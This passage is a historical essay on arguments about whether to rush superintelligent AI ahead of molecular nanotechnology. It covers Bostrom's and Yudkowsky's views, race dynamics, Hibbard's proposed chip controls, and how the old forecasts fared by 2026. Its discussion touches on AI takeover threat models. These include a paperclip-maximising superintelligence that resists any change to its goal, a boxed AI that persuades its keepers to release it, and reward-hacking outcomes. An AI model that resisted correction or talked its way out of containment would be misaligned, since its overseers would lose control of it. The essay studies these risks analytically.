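- People will have to face its dangers at some point whatever they do.
- It would reduce other dangers. A superintelligence could advise on policy, and it would speed up nanotechnology so much that the period between dangerous replicators and adequate defences would be shorter.
- Nanotechnology would do little to reduce the dangers of superintelligence if it came first. The main exception was uploading, which nanotechnology would make much easier. Anyone who thought that the first superintelligence should begin as a human mind might therefore prefer nanotechnology first.

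In November 2001 Bostrom had also told the list that a superintelligence would help keep the world safe from hostile minds that somebody might create later.

The second reason depends on shortening the time between the arrival of the replicators and the shields, since faster research brings both sooner. Suppose that attackers have a 7 per cent chance each year of destroying everyone while there is no defence. If the gap lasts five years, the total risk is about 30 per cent. If a superintelligence cuts the gap to a little over three months, the risk is about 2 per cent. This assumes that the attackers do not speed up too, so either the superintelligence must refuse to help them or they must have no access to it.

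Bostrom also recommended pursuing information technology, surveillance and ways of enhancing human intelligence as vigorously as possible. He did not discuss Yudkowsky's warning that faster computers would help careless people build an AI. A general push for information technology would probably make Bostrom's fourth danger worse while helping with others.

### "With great care, as soon as possible"

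Bostrom drew a firmer conclusion the next year in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). He expected a superintelligence to develop every technology people could already foresee, including mature molecular manufacturing and weapons that could probably disarm a nuclear power safely. If superintelligence came first, humanity might avoid the danger from nanotechnology, but if nanotechnology came first, humanity would have to survive the dangers from both. He concluded that the overall risk seemed lowest if people built superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible".

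Care and speed can conflict, and Bostrom spends much of the paper explaining why care matters. A superintelligence might have any goal at all. In his example, its only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, so it turns the Earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories. It would resist attempts to change this goal, for the reason Yudkowsky had given in 2001. Bostrom expected a friendly superintelligence to stay friendly for the same reason, but this also means that a mistake in the goal would be permanent. The step from human-level AI to superintelligence might take days, and even a machine on an isolated computer might persuade its keepers to let it out. He also warned that the makers might deliberately build it to serve only themselves.

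Bostrom did not estimate how long it would take to get the goal right, or how much delay would be worth accepting to do so. His conclusion is compatible with Yudkowsky's 2001 rule for when to stop improving an AI and launch it, but it can also justify launching next year or waiting fifty years, depending on what counts as great care.

### The arithmetic of the two orders

Bostrom proposed that people who want to help humanity should maximise the chance of avoiding existential disaster, a rule he called "Maxipok". On that standard, the better order is the one that gives humanity the better chance of surviving both technologies. He did not write this as a formula. The model below is not his, and its numbers are only illustrations. It uses four probabilities of disaster:

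- *a*: the danger from AI if AI comes first
- *n′*: the danger from nanotechnology after AI has arrived safely
- *n*: the danger from nanotechnology if it comes first
- *a′*: the danger from AI after people have survived nanotechnology

To survive, humanity has to get through both:

survival with AI first = (1 − *a*)(1 − *n′*)

survival with nanotechnology first = (1 − *n*)(1 − *a′*)

Suppose the risk from AI is 0.2 in either order, and the risk from nanotechnology is 0.3 if it comes first and 0.02 if a superintelligence is there to help, as in the example of the shortened gap. The chance of survival is then 0.8 × 0.98, or 0.784, with AI first, and 0.7 × 0.8, or 0.56, with nanotechnology first.

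Bostrom's first reason, that people must face AI anyway, amounts to setting *a* equal to *a′*. The danger from AI then cancels out of the comparison, so it is better for AI to arrive first whenever *n′* is smaller than *n*, even if AI is far more dangerous than nanotechnology. For example, if *a* and *a′* are both 0.9, the chance of survival is 0.098 with AI first and 0.07 with nanotechnology first. This is why Yudkowsky could say that the question of which technology was safer was beside the point.

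But the size of an unavoidable danger can depend on when one faces it. Hurrying may raise *a* because programmers have less time to test the AI's goals, and waiting may lower *a′* because researchers have more time. If the other values stay the same, building AI first no longer has an advantage once *a* reaches about 0.43. The table shows other combinations.

| Assumption | *a* | *a′* | Survival, AI first | Survival, nanotechnology first |
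|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing makes no difference to AI's danger | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.784 | 0.56 |
| Hurrying doubles it | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.588 | 0.56 |
| Waiting halves it | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.784 | 0.63 |
| Hurrying doubles it and waiting halves it | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.588 | 0.63 |
| AI is dangerous early, and cheap computers keep it so | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.588 | 0.42 |

In this example, the order reverses only if hurrying adds danger and waiting makes AI safer. If hurrying adds no danger, waiting cannot be the better choice, because even if the delay made AI perfectly safe, people would still have to survive nanotechnology first, and their chance of that is only 0.7. The last row represents Yudkowsky's fear that nanocomputers would let careless people build an AI by brute force. If he was right, *a′* could rise with time even while the theory of Friendliness improved.

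The result also depends heavily on how dangerous nanotechnology is. If *n* is 0.05 instead of 0.3, building AI first loses its advantage once hurrying raises *a* from 0.2 to about 0.22. If *n* is 0.7, *a* can rise to about 0.76. Someone as pessimistic about nanowar as Yudkowsky was in 1999 could therefore consistently accept a very careless AI project. Someone who agreed with Fabulich that nanotechnology was a distant prospect had almost no reason to accept any extra danger from AI.

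The model so far treats the order as a free choice, but a project that hurries can only make it more likely that AI comes first. Suppose the chance of that is 50 per cent without hurrying and 70 per cent with it. Hurrying would clearly help if it added no danger, but any danger it adds also applies in the cases where AI would have come first anyway. With the original values, hurrying therefore stops being worthwhile when *a* reaches about 0.27, far below 0.43. The limit would be lower still for a small institute with a few hundred thousand dollars, which could hardly change when either technology arrived. Its small size would also keep it from doing much harm, unless the AI it hurried to build was the one that worked.

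*Differential technological development*, by a researcher at the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, later made a similar calculation with survey figures. Participants at a 2008 Oxford conference on global catastrophes had given a median estimate of 19 per cent for human extinction by 2100, with AI accounting for 5 of the 19 percentage points. The researcher spread the other 14 points evenly over 2015 to 2100 and assumed that a safe AI would end those risks. On these assumptions, each year sooner that safe AI arrived would remove about 0.16 percentage points of other risk.

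But hurrying AI also left less time to prepare for it. If twenty more years of research would halve the risk from AI, each lost year adds 0.125 points, and hurrying is slightly safer on balance. If fifteen years would halve it, each lost year adds about 0.167 points, and hurrying is slightly more dangerous. Nobody could estimate the length of that research to within five years, so the researcher concluded that the effect of speeding up AI was unclear. The assumption that risk was spread evenly was also weak. If AI would arrive in 2050 and molecular manufacturing in 2060 without any intervention, getting AI sooner doesn't reduce the risk from molecular weapons, because AI would come first anyway.

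### Kurzweil's order

Kurzweil expected the opposite order and was not trying to change it. In 2005 he put full molecular manufacturing at around 2025 and strong AI, his term for AI beyond human ability, at around 2029. He thought either could help produce the other. Nanotechnology, for example, could supply tiny machines to scan a brain, and programmers could then copy the brain's methods. He expected the two to arrive close together because engineers in each field would use the best tools from the other.

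He also expected each new technology to counter the danger from the one before. Nanotechnology would end the threat from engineered viruses in the 2020s. Strong AI would eventually end the threat from hostile replicators, and would then be a greater threat itself. The claim about strong AI is Bostrom's argument for superintelligence, but on Kurzweil's dates the AI would arrive four years too late. At the 7 per cent a year used above, four years without a defence carry a risk of about 25 per cent. On Kurzweil's view, people therefore had to develop defences alongside nanotechnology, before they had an AI to help.

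He wanted a version of the active shield as a defence. He thought it had to be in place early, because the month of warning that Freitas expected while a swarm travelled round the globe might not exist. Attackers could first spread their machines for several weeks while consuming only one carbon atom in every thousand trillion. The machines would already be everywhere when they began to multiply rapidly, and they would need only about fifty doublings, or ninety minutes, to consume the rest of the carbon.

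Freitas believed that fixed factories could produce enough defenders without letting any defender copy itself. Kurzweil agreed for the early stages, but expected that the defenders would eventually have to replicate on the spot. He answered Joy's comparison with autoimmune disease by saying that people are still better off with an immune system than without one.

Kurzweil's main evidence that defence could keep up was the computer virus. Programmers had contained viruses well with almost no regulation, and he expected people to take deadly replicators far more seriously. But programmers had contained viruses by responding to one infection after another, and Kurzweil accepted that trial and error would not work for existential risks. The comparison supports him on small outbreaks that people survive and study, but it is weak evidence about whether defences would stop the first serious attack.

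In a July 2005 lecture in Vermont, Kurzweil (2006) argued that people could not simply relinquish dangerous technology. He thought a broad ban would need a totalitarian world government, would prolong disease and poverty, and, as Freitas and Merkle had argued, would mostly hold back responsible researchers. He did accept narrow, or "fine-grained", relinquishment. He wanted engineers to follow the Foresight Institute's rule against replicators that can survive in nature, with exceptions for the shield and for probes sent to other stars, and to use Merkle's broadcast architecture. He thought short moratoriums like the one on gene splicing in the 1970s might sometimes be useful, though probably not for nanotechnology. He put more weight on funding defences, and asked the US Congress for tens of billions of dollars a year, most of it at first for antiviral medicine.

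Kurzweil admitted that none of these safeguards would work on strong AI, because an intelligent machine could find its way around them. He considered Yudkowsky's work useful but did not think anyone could yet guarantee that an AI would share human values. He relied instead on an open market, where AI would develop in small steps and buyers would have to accept each one. He also expected AI to become part of people's bodies and brains, so that it would reflect human values "because it will be us".

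If Kurzweil was right about the merger, nanotechnology would considerably reduce the danger from AI, because it would supply the machines that made the merger possible. This resembles the exception Bostrom had made for uploading, and in the model it would lower *a′*. The merger would also take time, but Kurzweil thought there was enough because he did not expect a hard takeoff. He argued that a machine with the abilities of an average person would be no better at redesigning itself than a hundred people picked from a shopping mall, and that the enormous growth in intelligence would come only in the mid-2040s, some fifteen years after the first strong AI. A market can correct a bad product in fifteen years, but it could do nothing about Bostrom's superintelligence, which might take only days to emerge.

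## 2002 to 2010: From hurrying AI to fearing haste

Three years before Kurzweil published these dates, Yudkowsky (2002) complained in *How Kurzweil lost the Singularity* that Kurzweil predicted the future without trying to hurry it. He thought Kurzweil pictured ordinary industry producing superhuman minds and then continuing at the old pace. At a Foresight Institute gathering, Yudkowsky had asked him why AIs that thought a million times faster than people would not speed up technology. Kurzweil replied that they were another reason to expect Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power, to stay on course. Yudkowsky told SL4 that Kurzweil was "a man with an idea", while its members were "people with a cause", which at that time was still acceleration. The same month, he told the Extropians that he expected either a successful Singularity or human extinction.

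By his own account, Yudkowsky changed his mind before the end of the year. He saw what his early AI designs would really have done and decided he was not ready to build anything. On his website, he has since called everything he wrote in 2002 or earlier "completely obsolete", including *The Plan to Singularity* and *Creating Friendly AI*. He still believed that somebody would build a self-improving AI and that it mattered who did.

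### Moore's law as the deadline

In January 2002 some members of SL4 still expected nanotechnology to determine how soon the Singularity would arrive. The message *Paths to the Singularity* called the assembler the "critical threshold" in nanotechnology because the first one could build as many more as anyone wanted, and these could supply computing power almost at once.

A year later Dani Eder estimated the date of the Singularity from the price of computers. Eder put the brain's computing power at between 100 and 100,000 teraflops (a teraflop is a trillion operations a second) and estimated that a machine doing a design engineer's work around the clock would be worth about $3 million. Computers would therefore become cheaper than engineers at some price between $30,000 and $30 a teraflop. If prices halve every eighteen months, they take fifteen years to fall from the top of that range to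 the bottom. Eder allowed seven more years for people to put the computers to use.

Yudkowsky had also started to worry about time running out. On 9 December 2002 he wrote that he would gladly share his ideas for enhancing human intelligence with anyone who could spend at least $100 million a year and get past the drug regulators. But he added that humanity was not attentive enough to support such projects, and that "Moore's Law goes on ticking".

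These are only a few messages from a busy list, but they fit what he wrote over the next few years. The new deadline changed the case for hurrying. Unlike nanowar, faster computers gave him no particular date to beat, and a team that hurries to get ahead of careless rivals may become careless itself.

### Hibbard's rules for large computers

Hibbard also feared an unsafe AI, but he wanted governments to prevent it. His critique of the Singularity Institute in May 2003 started a long argument on SL4, and on 26 May he set out three options for governments. They could ban AI, as Joy wanted; leave it alone, which he took to be the policy of the Institute and most of the list; or regulate it. He thought a ban was technically impossible. He also thought leaving AI alone was politically impossible, because films had taught people to fear intelligent machines, and voters would demand action once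 real machines began to surprise them. He put the probability of an unsafe AI without regulation close to 1.

Hibbard expected governments to have time. He thought the first intelligent machines might be decades away, because researchers had not worked out how to connect a word such as "horse" to the sight, sound and smell of horses. He expected the Singularity to take years or decades more, since a mind needs experience to learn good judgement. Goertzel thought the main disagreement was about how fast AI would improve. If it improves slowly, inspectors and outside reviewers can examine it along the way, but in a hard takeoff they may have no chance to. Goertzel expected something in between, which did not reassure him.

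One objection to regulation was that it would slow down the projects that obeyed it and let an outlaw win. Hibbard answered that outlaws would be slowed down too, because they would have to hide their computers, staff and network traffic. He added that a frightened public might pay for a government project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. AI had once been supposed to forestall nanotechnology, but Hibbard conceded that an outlaw might use AI to make grey goo. He still thought regulation would reduce the risk of an unsafe AI by more than it increased the risk of grey goo.

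Yudkowsky replied by asking for one specific, enforceable rule that would improve the chances of a safe Singularity, a challenge he said no supporter of regulation had yet met. Three days later Hibbard drafted one. It would require any machine that learned and could perform more than about 10¹⁵ operations a second to start with human happiness as its only value. A second program, trained by experts, would recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language.

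To enforce the rule, Hibbard proposed controlling chips, since few companies can make them even though anyone can buy them. Manufacturers could give powerful chips a circuit to detect when someone had joined many of them together on one problem, and to shut them down unless the owner had an inspection certificate. Or they could sell the most powerful chips only to inspected computer centres. In the strict version, only a government project could build large learning machines. In the milder one, private projects could get licences if they accepted inspectors on their design teams. Treaties would set up an international inspectorate like the one for nuclear energy. In another message, Hibbard wanted anyone who taught a young AI to pass the kind of screening given to people who control major weapons.

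The controls on chips are the best part of this plan. Earlier that month, Yudkowsky had agreed that the largest computers were the most dangerous, though for a different reason. He thought people who did not understand intelligence might use them to create an AI by brute force. A limit on large computers would make that harder, whether or not one trusts politicians. It also answers his 2001 argument that nobody could hold back the computer industry, since Hibbard would have left most of the industry alone.

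But the limit would not have lasted. Hibbard's example supercomputer performed 4 × 10¹³ operations a second, a twenty-fifth of his threshold. If the fastest machines doubled in speed every year, they would pass it in under five years, although he thought intelligent machines were decades away. Better software could also make intelligence possible on machines below the limit, and he admitted that the limit would fail if Goertzel's program reached human intelligence at 10¹¹ operations a second.

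### What to ask of the first AI

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, explained what he thought a team should ask an AI to do if the team was the first to build one. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would do what he asked but would not help him. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to work out what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster" and were more like the people they wished they were. It would act on the wishes that most people would then share, and leave matters open where they would disagree.

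The AI would first find out what should replace it. People might prefer a different AI, a constitution or something nobody had thought of. Yudkowsky hoped that the first version would give humanity "a breathing space to grow up".

He also wanted to remove a reason for racing. If people expect the winner to impose its values on everyone, they have a motive to hurry or fight. He imagined al-Qaeda programmers writing the first superintelligence and sincerely afraid of making a mistake. He would not advise them to trust their own convictions, so he could not consistently trust his own. He thought they would likewise advise him not to trust his, and that both sides would end up consulting all of humanity.

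He worried more about "brilliant young well-intentioned university AI researchers" with venture capital than about terrorists, because he thought the researchers were far more likely to finish first and would do just as much damage. This was a considerable change from 2001, when he had relied on the brightest researchers being the most likely to make their AI Friendly.

In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, Hibbard (2005) found the new theory clearer than the old guidelines but thought it still neglected politics before the Singularity. He was right, because a careless company can ignore Yudkowsky's goal, even if careful teams that accept it have less to fight over. Yudkowsky knew of at most one project that was careful enough.

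### The easier engineering problem

Yudkowsky thought programmers had to choose a good goal, specify it so that it meant what they thought it meant, and make sure the AI kept it while rewriting itself. He thought they were most likely to fail at specifying the goal, and that choosing it was not the hardest part. An AI rewarded by a button press for pleasing its users may fill the solar system with representations of reward, and one trained to make people smile may fill it with tiny smiley faces.

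Hibbard's draft law required something close to smiles. Replying to a later version of the criticism, Hibbard (2006) protested that Yudkowsky had confused his idea with a failed US Army experiment on neural networks. By then Hibbard had moved on to other proposals. A better program might recognise happiness more reliably, but a mistake in a law is more dangerous than a mistake in one design, because every project that obeyed the law would make it.

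To wipe out humanity, a team needs only an AI that keeps improving itself, with almost any goal. Yudkowsky listed several ways to get one:

- Try many designs, find a few that work, and join them together without understanding why they work.
- Use a method that does not hold the goal steady, such as directed evolution.
- Hold the goal steady without understanding how to choose one that does what the programmers intend.
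- Wait for computers that are fast enough to make up for a lack of insight.

A self-improving Friendly AI has to meet all the requirements of a dangerous one and several more, so it cannot be easier to build. Its makers also have to give up most of the methods on this list, which are probably the quickest. This undermines Yudkowsky's 2001 estimate that Friendliness would take at most a tenth as much programming as the rest of the AI. In December 2004 he told SL4 that nobody can say how hard a problem is without knowing exactly how to solve it, which applies to his own estimate too.

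*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* allowed the programmers to stop the AI but not to steer it. They might get three attempts at a starting design, and an outside judge might look at the predicted result and answer only yes or no. Yudkowsky wrote that until the final launch they could always refuse to go on, and "humanity will be no worse off than before". That is true only if no rival is close behind. Stopping protects people from the team's own mistakes, but if another team is a month from launching a careless AI, a year's delay may let that AI arrive first.

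### Speeding and slowing technologies

In 2006 Yudkowsky wrote "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", a chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Bostrom and Milan Ćirković published in 2008. In a draft, he asked people who linked to *Creating Friendly AI* to link to the chapter instead.

He sorted strategies by how many people must cooperate. A single well-funded group can speed up a technology, but slowing one down usually takes a majority, for instance of voters or countries. Giving one up altogether takes everyone, which he considered unworkable. He therefore advised people to ask which technologies they could realistically speed up or slow down, and which of these should come first. This is Bostrom's differential technological development, with more attention to who would have to carry it out.

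Yudkowsky still wanted Friendly AI to come before nanotechnology, for the reason he had given in 2001. He also still doubted that shields could arrive before weapons. He pointed out that people had guns for centuries before they had bullet-proof vests, and that nothing yet stops a nuclear explosion. In a blog post, *Total Nano Domination*, he suggested that nanotechnology could automate much of its own supply chain, so he still thought it could be dangerous.

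His view of computing power had changed more. In 2001 he had opposed slowing progress in computing because that might let nanotechnology get ahead of AI. He now considered any technology that increased computing power a net harm, since it made AI easier to build without making Friendliness easier. He called this "Moore's Law of Mad Science," under which the IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every eighteen months. He had once hoped to buy nanocomputers for his own brute-force AI, but they were now a reason for him to want nanotechnology to arrive later.

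Yudkowsky qualified his preference for putting AI first with "all else being equal", so it was not a reason to hurry if hurrying would make AI more dangerous. The chapter kept the order of technologies from *The Plan to Singularity* but dropped the timetable, giving no date for nanotechnological war by which AI had to be ready.

### Best and adequate

The December 2004 message was a reply to Justin Corwin, who had tried to explain to investors how AI could make money. Corwin expected slow progress that would yield profitable products for years, and wrote that people would build AI long before they could prepare for the results. Yudkowsky complained that Corwin had left out both self-improvement and the survival of the species. Corwin had also defended his approach by doubting that a small nonprofit could succeed. Yudkowsky answered that a plan has to work whatever is wrong with other people's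 plans. "Being the best counts for absolutely nothing," he wrote, arguing that a project has to be adequate, which is harder.

In the 2008 essay *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he explained how he had learned this. Even after he accepted that nanotechnology could kill everyone, he still believed that if humanity survived, its AI would be too intelligent to go wrong. Once he took up Friendly AI, he knew in principle that it could fail, but he compared himself to a teenager who knows that cars crash and does not wear a seat belt. In late 2002 he realised that "Nature was allowed to kill me", however good his intentions or his arguments. Even having the best project in the world would not protect him, because he was not being "graded on a curve".

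Yudkowsky thought that fear of rivals had kept him from seeing this. He wrote that AI researchers can easily imagine a headline announcing that someone else has won, but not their own mistake killing six billion people. So when they hear about Friendly AI, they answer that a team that delays for safety will lose to one that does not. He used to say the same, and had argued carefully for accepting the risk of going ahead without full knowledge, when he did not know enough to tell how large the risk was.

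He concluded that he should have refused to proceed until he knew "positively that the ground is safe". This was hard to say in a field that respected people for having code, or at least for being ready to write some. A researcher who admitted he was still working out how to build a safe AI got little credit from the public or his colleagues.

The essay was written from memory six years later, but Yudkowsky's messages support it. He had admitted in 2003 that his theory was incomplete, which is almost the same idea as the sentence about being adequate. As a general rule, though, the sentence is too strong. If the best project has a 30 per cent chance of success and the others have none, being the best matters a great deal. It counts for nothing only if even the best project is almost certain to fail. Yudkowsky believed this about the projects he knew, because he thought only a tiny fraction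 of possible designs were safe. The essay therefore depends on that claim, which he stated but did not prove there.

### Legg's objection

Shane Legg, an AI researcher who later co-founded DeepMind, argued against this plan in the comments on the essay. As he understood it, Yudkowsky wanted to solve Friendliness first and build a powerful AI only afterwards. Legg thought that safety work without a concrete AI design would probably miss important things. He also expected Friendliness to take longer than the first powerful AI, so a team that insisted on solving Friendliness first would probably lose the race. Yudkowsky's group was one small group among many, attempting a harder version of the problem with fewer of the available methods. Legg wrote that if it was not first, its work was unlikely to affect the future.

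Yudkowsky replied that Friendliness determined which AI designs were acceptable, so a team could not add it as a separate part. He had already found basic problems that looked fatal to him but that other researchers wanted to skip. He thought people could not see what the problem required until they had put their rivals and the "ticking clock" completely out of their minds.

Legg then restated his position. If somebody was going to switch on a superintelligent machine, he preferred one that would probably kill everyone to one that almost certainly would. He wanted to "maximise the safety of the first powerful AGI". Vladimir Nesov, another commenter, replied that safety was such a small target that missing it narrowly was as bad as missing it by a lot.

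An example with invented numbers shows how much the case for hurrying depends on the chance that a hurried AI would be safe. Suppose all other projects would end in disaster. A careful team has a 2 per cent chance of finishing first and a 90 per cent chance of getting its AI right, so it gives humanity a 1.8 per cent chance of survival. A hurried team has a 20 per cent chance of finishing first. If its AI has a 10 per cent chance of being safe, humanity's chance is 2 per cent, and hurrying is slightly better. If Nesov is right and the hurried AI has only a 1 per cent chance of being safe, humanity's chance falls to 0.2 per cent.

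The example supports Legg in another way. If the careful team could give its rivals' AIs even a 5 per cent chance of being safe, the total chance of a safe AI would rise from 1.8 to 6.7 per cent, more than either team could achieve by trying to win. So if partial safety is possible, Legg's goal of making the first AI safer, whoever builds it, is better than a small group's attempt to be first. Nesov partly agreed, writing that a team that persuaded the likely winner to let it work on Friendliness would have turned the winner's project into a safe one.

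Other commenters looked for a rule on when to stop preparing. One suggested that a careful team should continue its research until the last moment it could still beat its competitors. Another thought it could be right to cut back on precautions because a rival was more reckless, but warned that people in an arms race apply this reasoning in a biased way. One reply to Legg conceded that a design with a 1 per cent chance of success would be worth launching if disaster was otherwise 99.9 per cent certain. Yudkowsky had given the same rule in 2001. He now thought a hurried design had much worse odds and no longer trusted people in a race to estimate them, though he had not refuted the rule's arithmetic.

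When Samantha Atkins asked whether any human could be certain that an AI was safe, Yudkowsky said he was not asking for certainty. He wanted an exact statement of the AI's goal and a mathematical proof that the program had that goal, assuming the chips worked properly. According to a 2008 paper by Hibbard, Legg had offered a proof that nobody can prove what an AI will achieve in the physical world, and Yudkowsky had answered that he wanted to prove only that its intentions would stay friendly. Nobody in 2008 was close to producing even this more limited proof, and a company with impatient investors was unlikely to wait for it.

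### Secrecy

The race also changed Yudkowsky's reasons for keeping the work private. In July 2001 he had given the Extropians practical reasons why open source would not suit AI: volunteers do best when they understand what they are building, already have a program that does something interesting, and do not need to work closely together. By 2004 he was worried about theft. Corwin feared that spies and pirates would take away AI companies' lead, and Yudkowsky thought this was too mild a description of the spread of a technology that could wipe out the world. He planned to build an AI so closely fitted to one purpose that thieves could not use it for another, but admitted that they might still destroy the world with it.

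Goertzel made his next project, OpenCog, open source. According to *Snowdenizing UFAI*, he hoped to speed up people willing to show their work, even if secretive and less careful teams also used the code. Hibbard argued for open source in his 2008 paper because he thought the public could not otherwise detect corruption.

Publishing a design lets outsiders find its mistakes, but it also lets a careless team copy it. A group could try to avoid choosing between openness and secrecy by publishing its work on safety and keeping its work on AI secret. But if Friendliness determines the whole design, as Yudkowsky argued in his reply to Legg, a useful account of the safety work would reveal much of the AI work.

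### Who may enter the race

In May 2006, before the first Singularity Summit at Stanford University, Hibbard (2006) asked in *a question for Eliezer Yudkowsky* whether the Institute meant to build AI before anyone else and "take over the world before governments have time to react". If not, he wanted to know how it would get others to use its design without government help. James Hughes, director of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, agreed that people had neglected regulation and thought moderate rules might prevent demands for a complete ban.

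At the next summit, in September 2007, Hughes suggested that perhaps only governments should own dangerous AIs, as with nuclear weapons. Voss told the same audience that AI would almost certainly arrive in less than ten years and quite likely in less than five. Bailey (2007), a sympathetic reporter, doubted in *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?* that governments could be trusted with AI or could stop others from building it in secret. He concluded that everyone should hope the Singularity Institute created a friendly AI first.

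Yudkowsky thought so too. In the same 2004 message in which he said that being the best counted for nothing, he wrote that survival required someone to build a Friendly AI before somebody else "hacks together" a self-improving AI. He had given up only the argument that his side should go ahead now because others would be worse. He now held that a team had to meet a fixed standard before it launched anything, however bad its rivals were. The Institute did not meet that standard itself, so it also stopped preparing to write an AI.

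This was an improvement on the plan of 2000, under which Yudkowsky would have launched an AI whose goals he had barely considered. But a standard restrains only the people who accept it, so the Institute needed another way to deal with everyone else. Yudkowsky had dismissed most of the possibilities in 2001.

In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) still thought a restrictive treaty would be hard to enforce, but they recommended research on international cooperation to avoid an arms race that the competitor "most willing to trade off safety measures for speed" might win. They also wanted research on safe brain emulation, which Yudkowsky had rejected when den Otter proposed it. They set no date for AI and no deadline based on nanotechnology, and they expected AI to depend more on new ideas than on Moore's law. If they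 were right about that, there was more time for theory than earlier deadlines had suggested, though an insight could also come without warning.

In Open Philanthropy's *conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Yudkowsky said that the Institute did not have to build the AI itself, but that the project would need far more concern for safety than any he could see, and would need it from the start. He had never had much hope of approaching a reckless project at the last minute with results that would make its AI safe. That makes Legg's objection harder to answer. If late advice does not help, a careful group has to finish first or win over the leading project early, and the Institute had stopped trying to finish first but had not yet won over the leading project.

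## 2010 to 2026: How the forecasts and the race argument fared

By the time of that conversation in 2013, both of the years to which Yudkowsky had given even odds for nanotechnology, 2012 and then 2010, had passed without an assembler. As of December 2026 nobody has publicly shown an assembler or a nanofactory, and no country has fought a nanowar. Most of the people who gave near dates, for either technology, were wrong:

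| Forecast | Date given | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Drexler, 1995: nanotechnology | 2015 | Wrong |
| Yudkowsky, 1999: nanowar | Before 2015 | Wrong |
| Yudkowsky, 1999: a seed AI passes human ability | 2020 | Wrong as stated |
| Singularity Institute, 2000: its own AI passes human ability | 2005 to 2020, probably 2008 or 2010 | Wrong |
| Foresight Institute, 2000: full nanotechnology | "Still decades away" | Right so far |
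| Brown, 2000: basic nanotechnology | 2010 to 2030 | Open |
| Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, 2005: general-purpose molecular manufacturing | Likely within ten years | Wrong |
| Kurzweil, 2005: full molecular manufacturing | About 2025 | Wrong |
| Kurzweil, 2005: strong AI | About 2029 | Open |
| Voss, 2007: human-level AI | Almost certainly within ten years | Wrong |

Yudkowsky's figures implied only about a one-in-forty chance that nanotechnology would arrive after 2020, so his error was large even by his own estimate.

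### Why nobody built an assembler

The 2015 inquiry by GiveWell and its partner Open Philanthropy found no agreement on how to develop atomically precise manufacturing, the later name for molecular manufacturing, or on when anyone might succeed. A panel of the US National Academy of Sciences had not identified any specific mistake in Drexler's calculations, but it did not trust them to predict how fast or accurately a future factory would work. Britain's Royal Society had been dismissive, though GiveWell thought its criticism might apply only to Drexler's older idea of free-moving assemblers. Most of GiveWell's interviewees found some form of the technology plausible. Drexler and Phoenix thought that with enough money and an agreed approach, a version powerful enough to be dangerous might be possible within a decade. The other three experts expected it later.

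They also disagreed about why progress had been slow. Drexler blamed the lack of agreement about what was feasible, while the physicist Richard Jones mainly blamed the difficulty of the science. Nobody had spent enough to find out who was right. The US government was putting more than $1.5 billion a year into nanotechnology, broadly defined to include new materials and coatings, but had no focused programme for atomically precise manufacturing. The Foresight Institute's entire revenue in 2013 was about $814,000. Jones estimated that $150 million over ten years would make the field significantly larger.

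The people GiveWell spoke to thought that a close observer of nanotechnology would be extremely unlikely to be surprised by a sudden jump in dangerous abilities, unless somebody ran a secret project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. GiveWell concluded that the technology did not yet pose a significant risk. The finding about warning mattered most for the race argument, because if dangerous nanotechnology would be visible years ahead, nobody needs to take risks with AI until the signs appear.

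Drexler told Open Philanthropy in January 2015 that he did not expect nanofactories in the next ten years, although a well-organised effort might produce one. That forecast has held up. He also remarked that the AI field had a technical research agenda for safety and his own had none. In 2000 the situation had been nearly the reverse. The Foresight Institute had detailed rules for replicators, while Yudkowsky had written little in his plan about what goals his AI would have.

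### The 2020 date for AI

Yudkowsky's March 1999 forecast of 2020 was for a seed AI that had passed human ability, and nothing like that existed in 2020. The most striking new system that year was OpenAI's GPT-3, a language model trained on a vast amount of human writing. It could write fluent text on almost any subject, but it did not redesign itself and was well short of a person in many ways. One could generously say that general-purpose AI began to work around 2020, but this is a much weaker claim than his. By late 2026, AI agents were doing a growing share of the research at the companies that build them, which is closer to what he meant, but some years late.

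AI also arrived by a different route from the one Yudkowsky had imagined. The researcher Ben Garfinkel (2022) reviewed several of Yudkowsky's old predictions in *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. According to the post, Yudkowsky told Robin Hanson in a 2008 debate that he tended to picture "a brain in a box in a basement", meaning that a small team would have a deep insight, write a program and set off an intelligence explosion with little computing power. Hanson thought that computing power and accumulated content would matter more. The leading systems have since needed enormous amounts of computing power and data, which fits Hanson's view better. But Hanson did not foresee how they would work either, and he had praised Cyc, Lenat's collection of common-sense statements.

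In a discussion that Ngo and Yudkowsky published in late 2021, Yudkowsky called GPT-3 some evidence for the view of "Dario", who had made something like an advance prediction of it. He meant Dario Amodei, who had worked on GPT-3 and by then ran the AI company Anthropic. Yudkowsky had made a better guess himself in 2001, when he argued that programmers with more computing power need less insight. His idea that AI could be built in a basement came from his related belief that insight makes up for a lack of computers.

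He also put the two technologies in the wrong order. On any reading of the record, AI was going to arrive before nanotechnology without his help. If the Singularity Institute had sped it up, the world would have taken on whatever danger the haste added without gaining any protection from nanowar. Fabulich, who thought in 2000 that nanotechnology would have to wait for AI, was right about the order. It won't be clear whether he was right about the reason until somebody builds an assembler.

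### Arms races without nanotechnology

As nanotechnology came to seem less of a deadline, the Singularity Institute's researchers turned to the race between AI projects. In 2011 Carl Shulman of the Institute and Stuart Armstrong, who soon joined Bostrom's institute at Oxford, compared an AI arms race with the race for the atomic bomb. They did not think automated weapons would upset the balance between great powers, because a country with slightly worse drones can still deter an attack with nuclear missiles. They worried instead about AI that speeds up research. The first five nuclear powers tested their bombs years apart, in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964. If the leader's AI packs decades of progress into a few months, a gap of even one year could leave its rivals many generations of technology behind, and the leader might then be able to disarm them safely. Gubrud had made the same argument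 about replicators that keep doubling in number.

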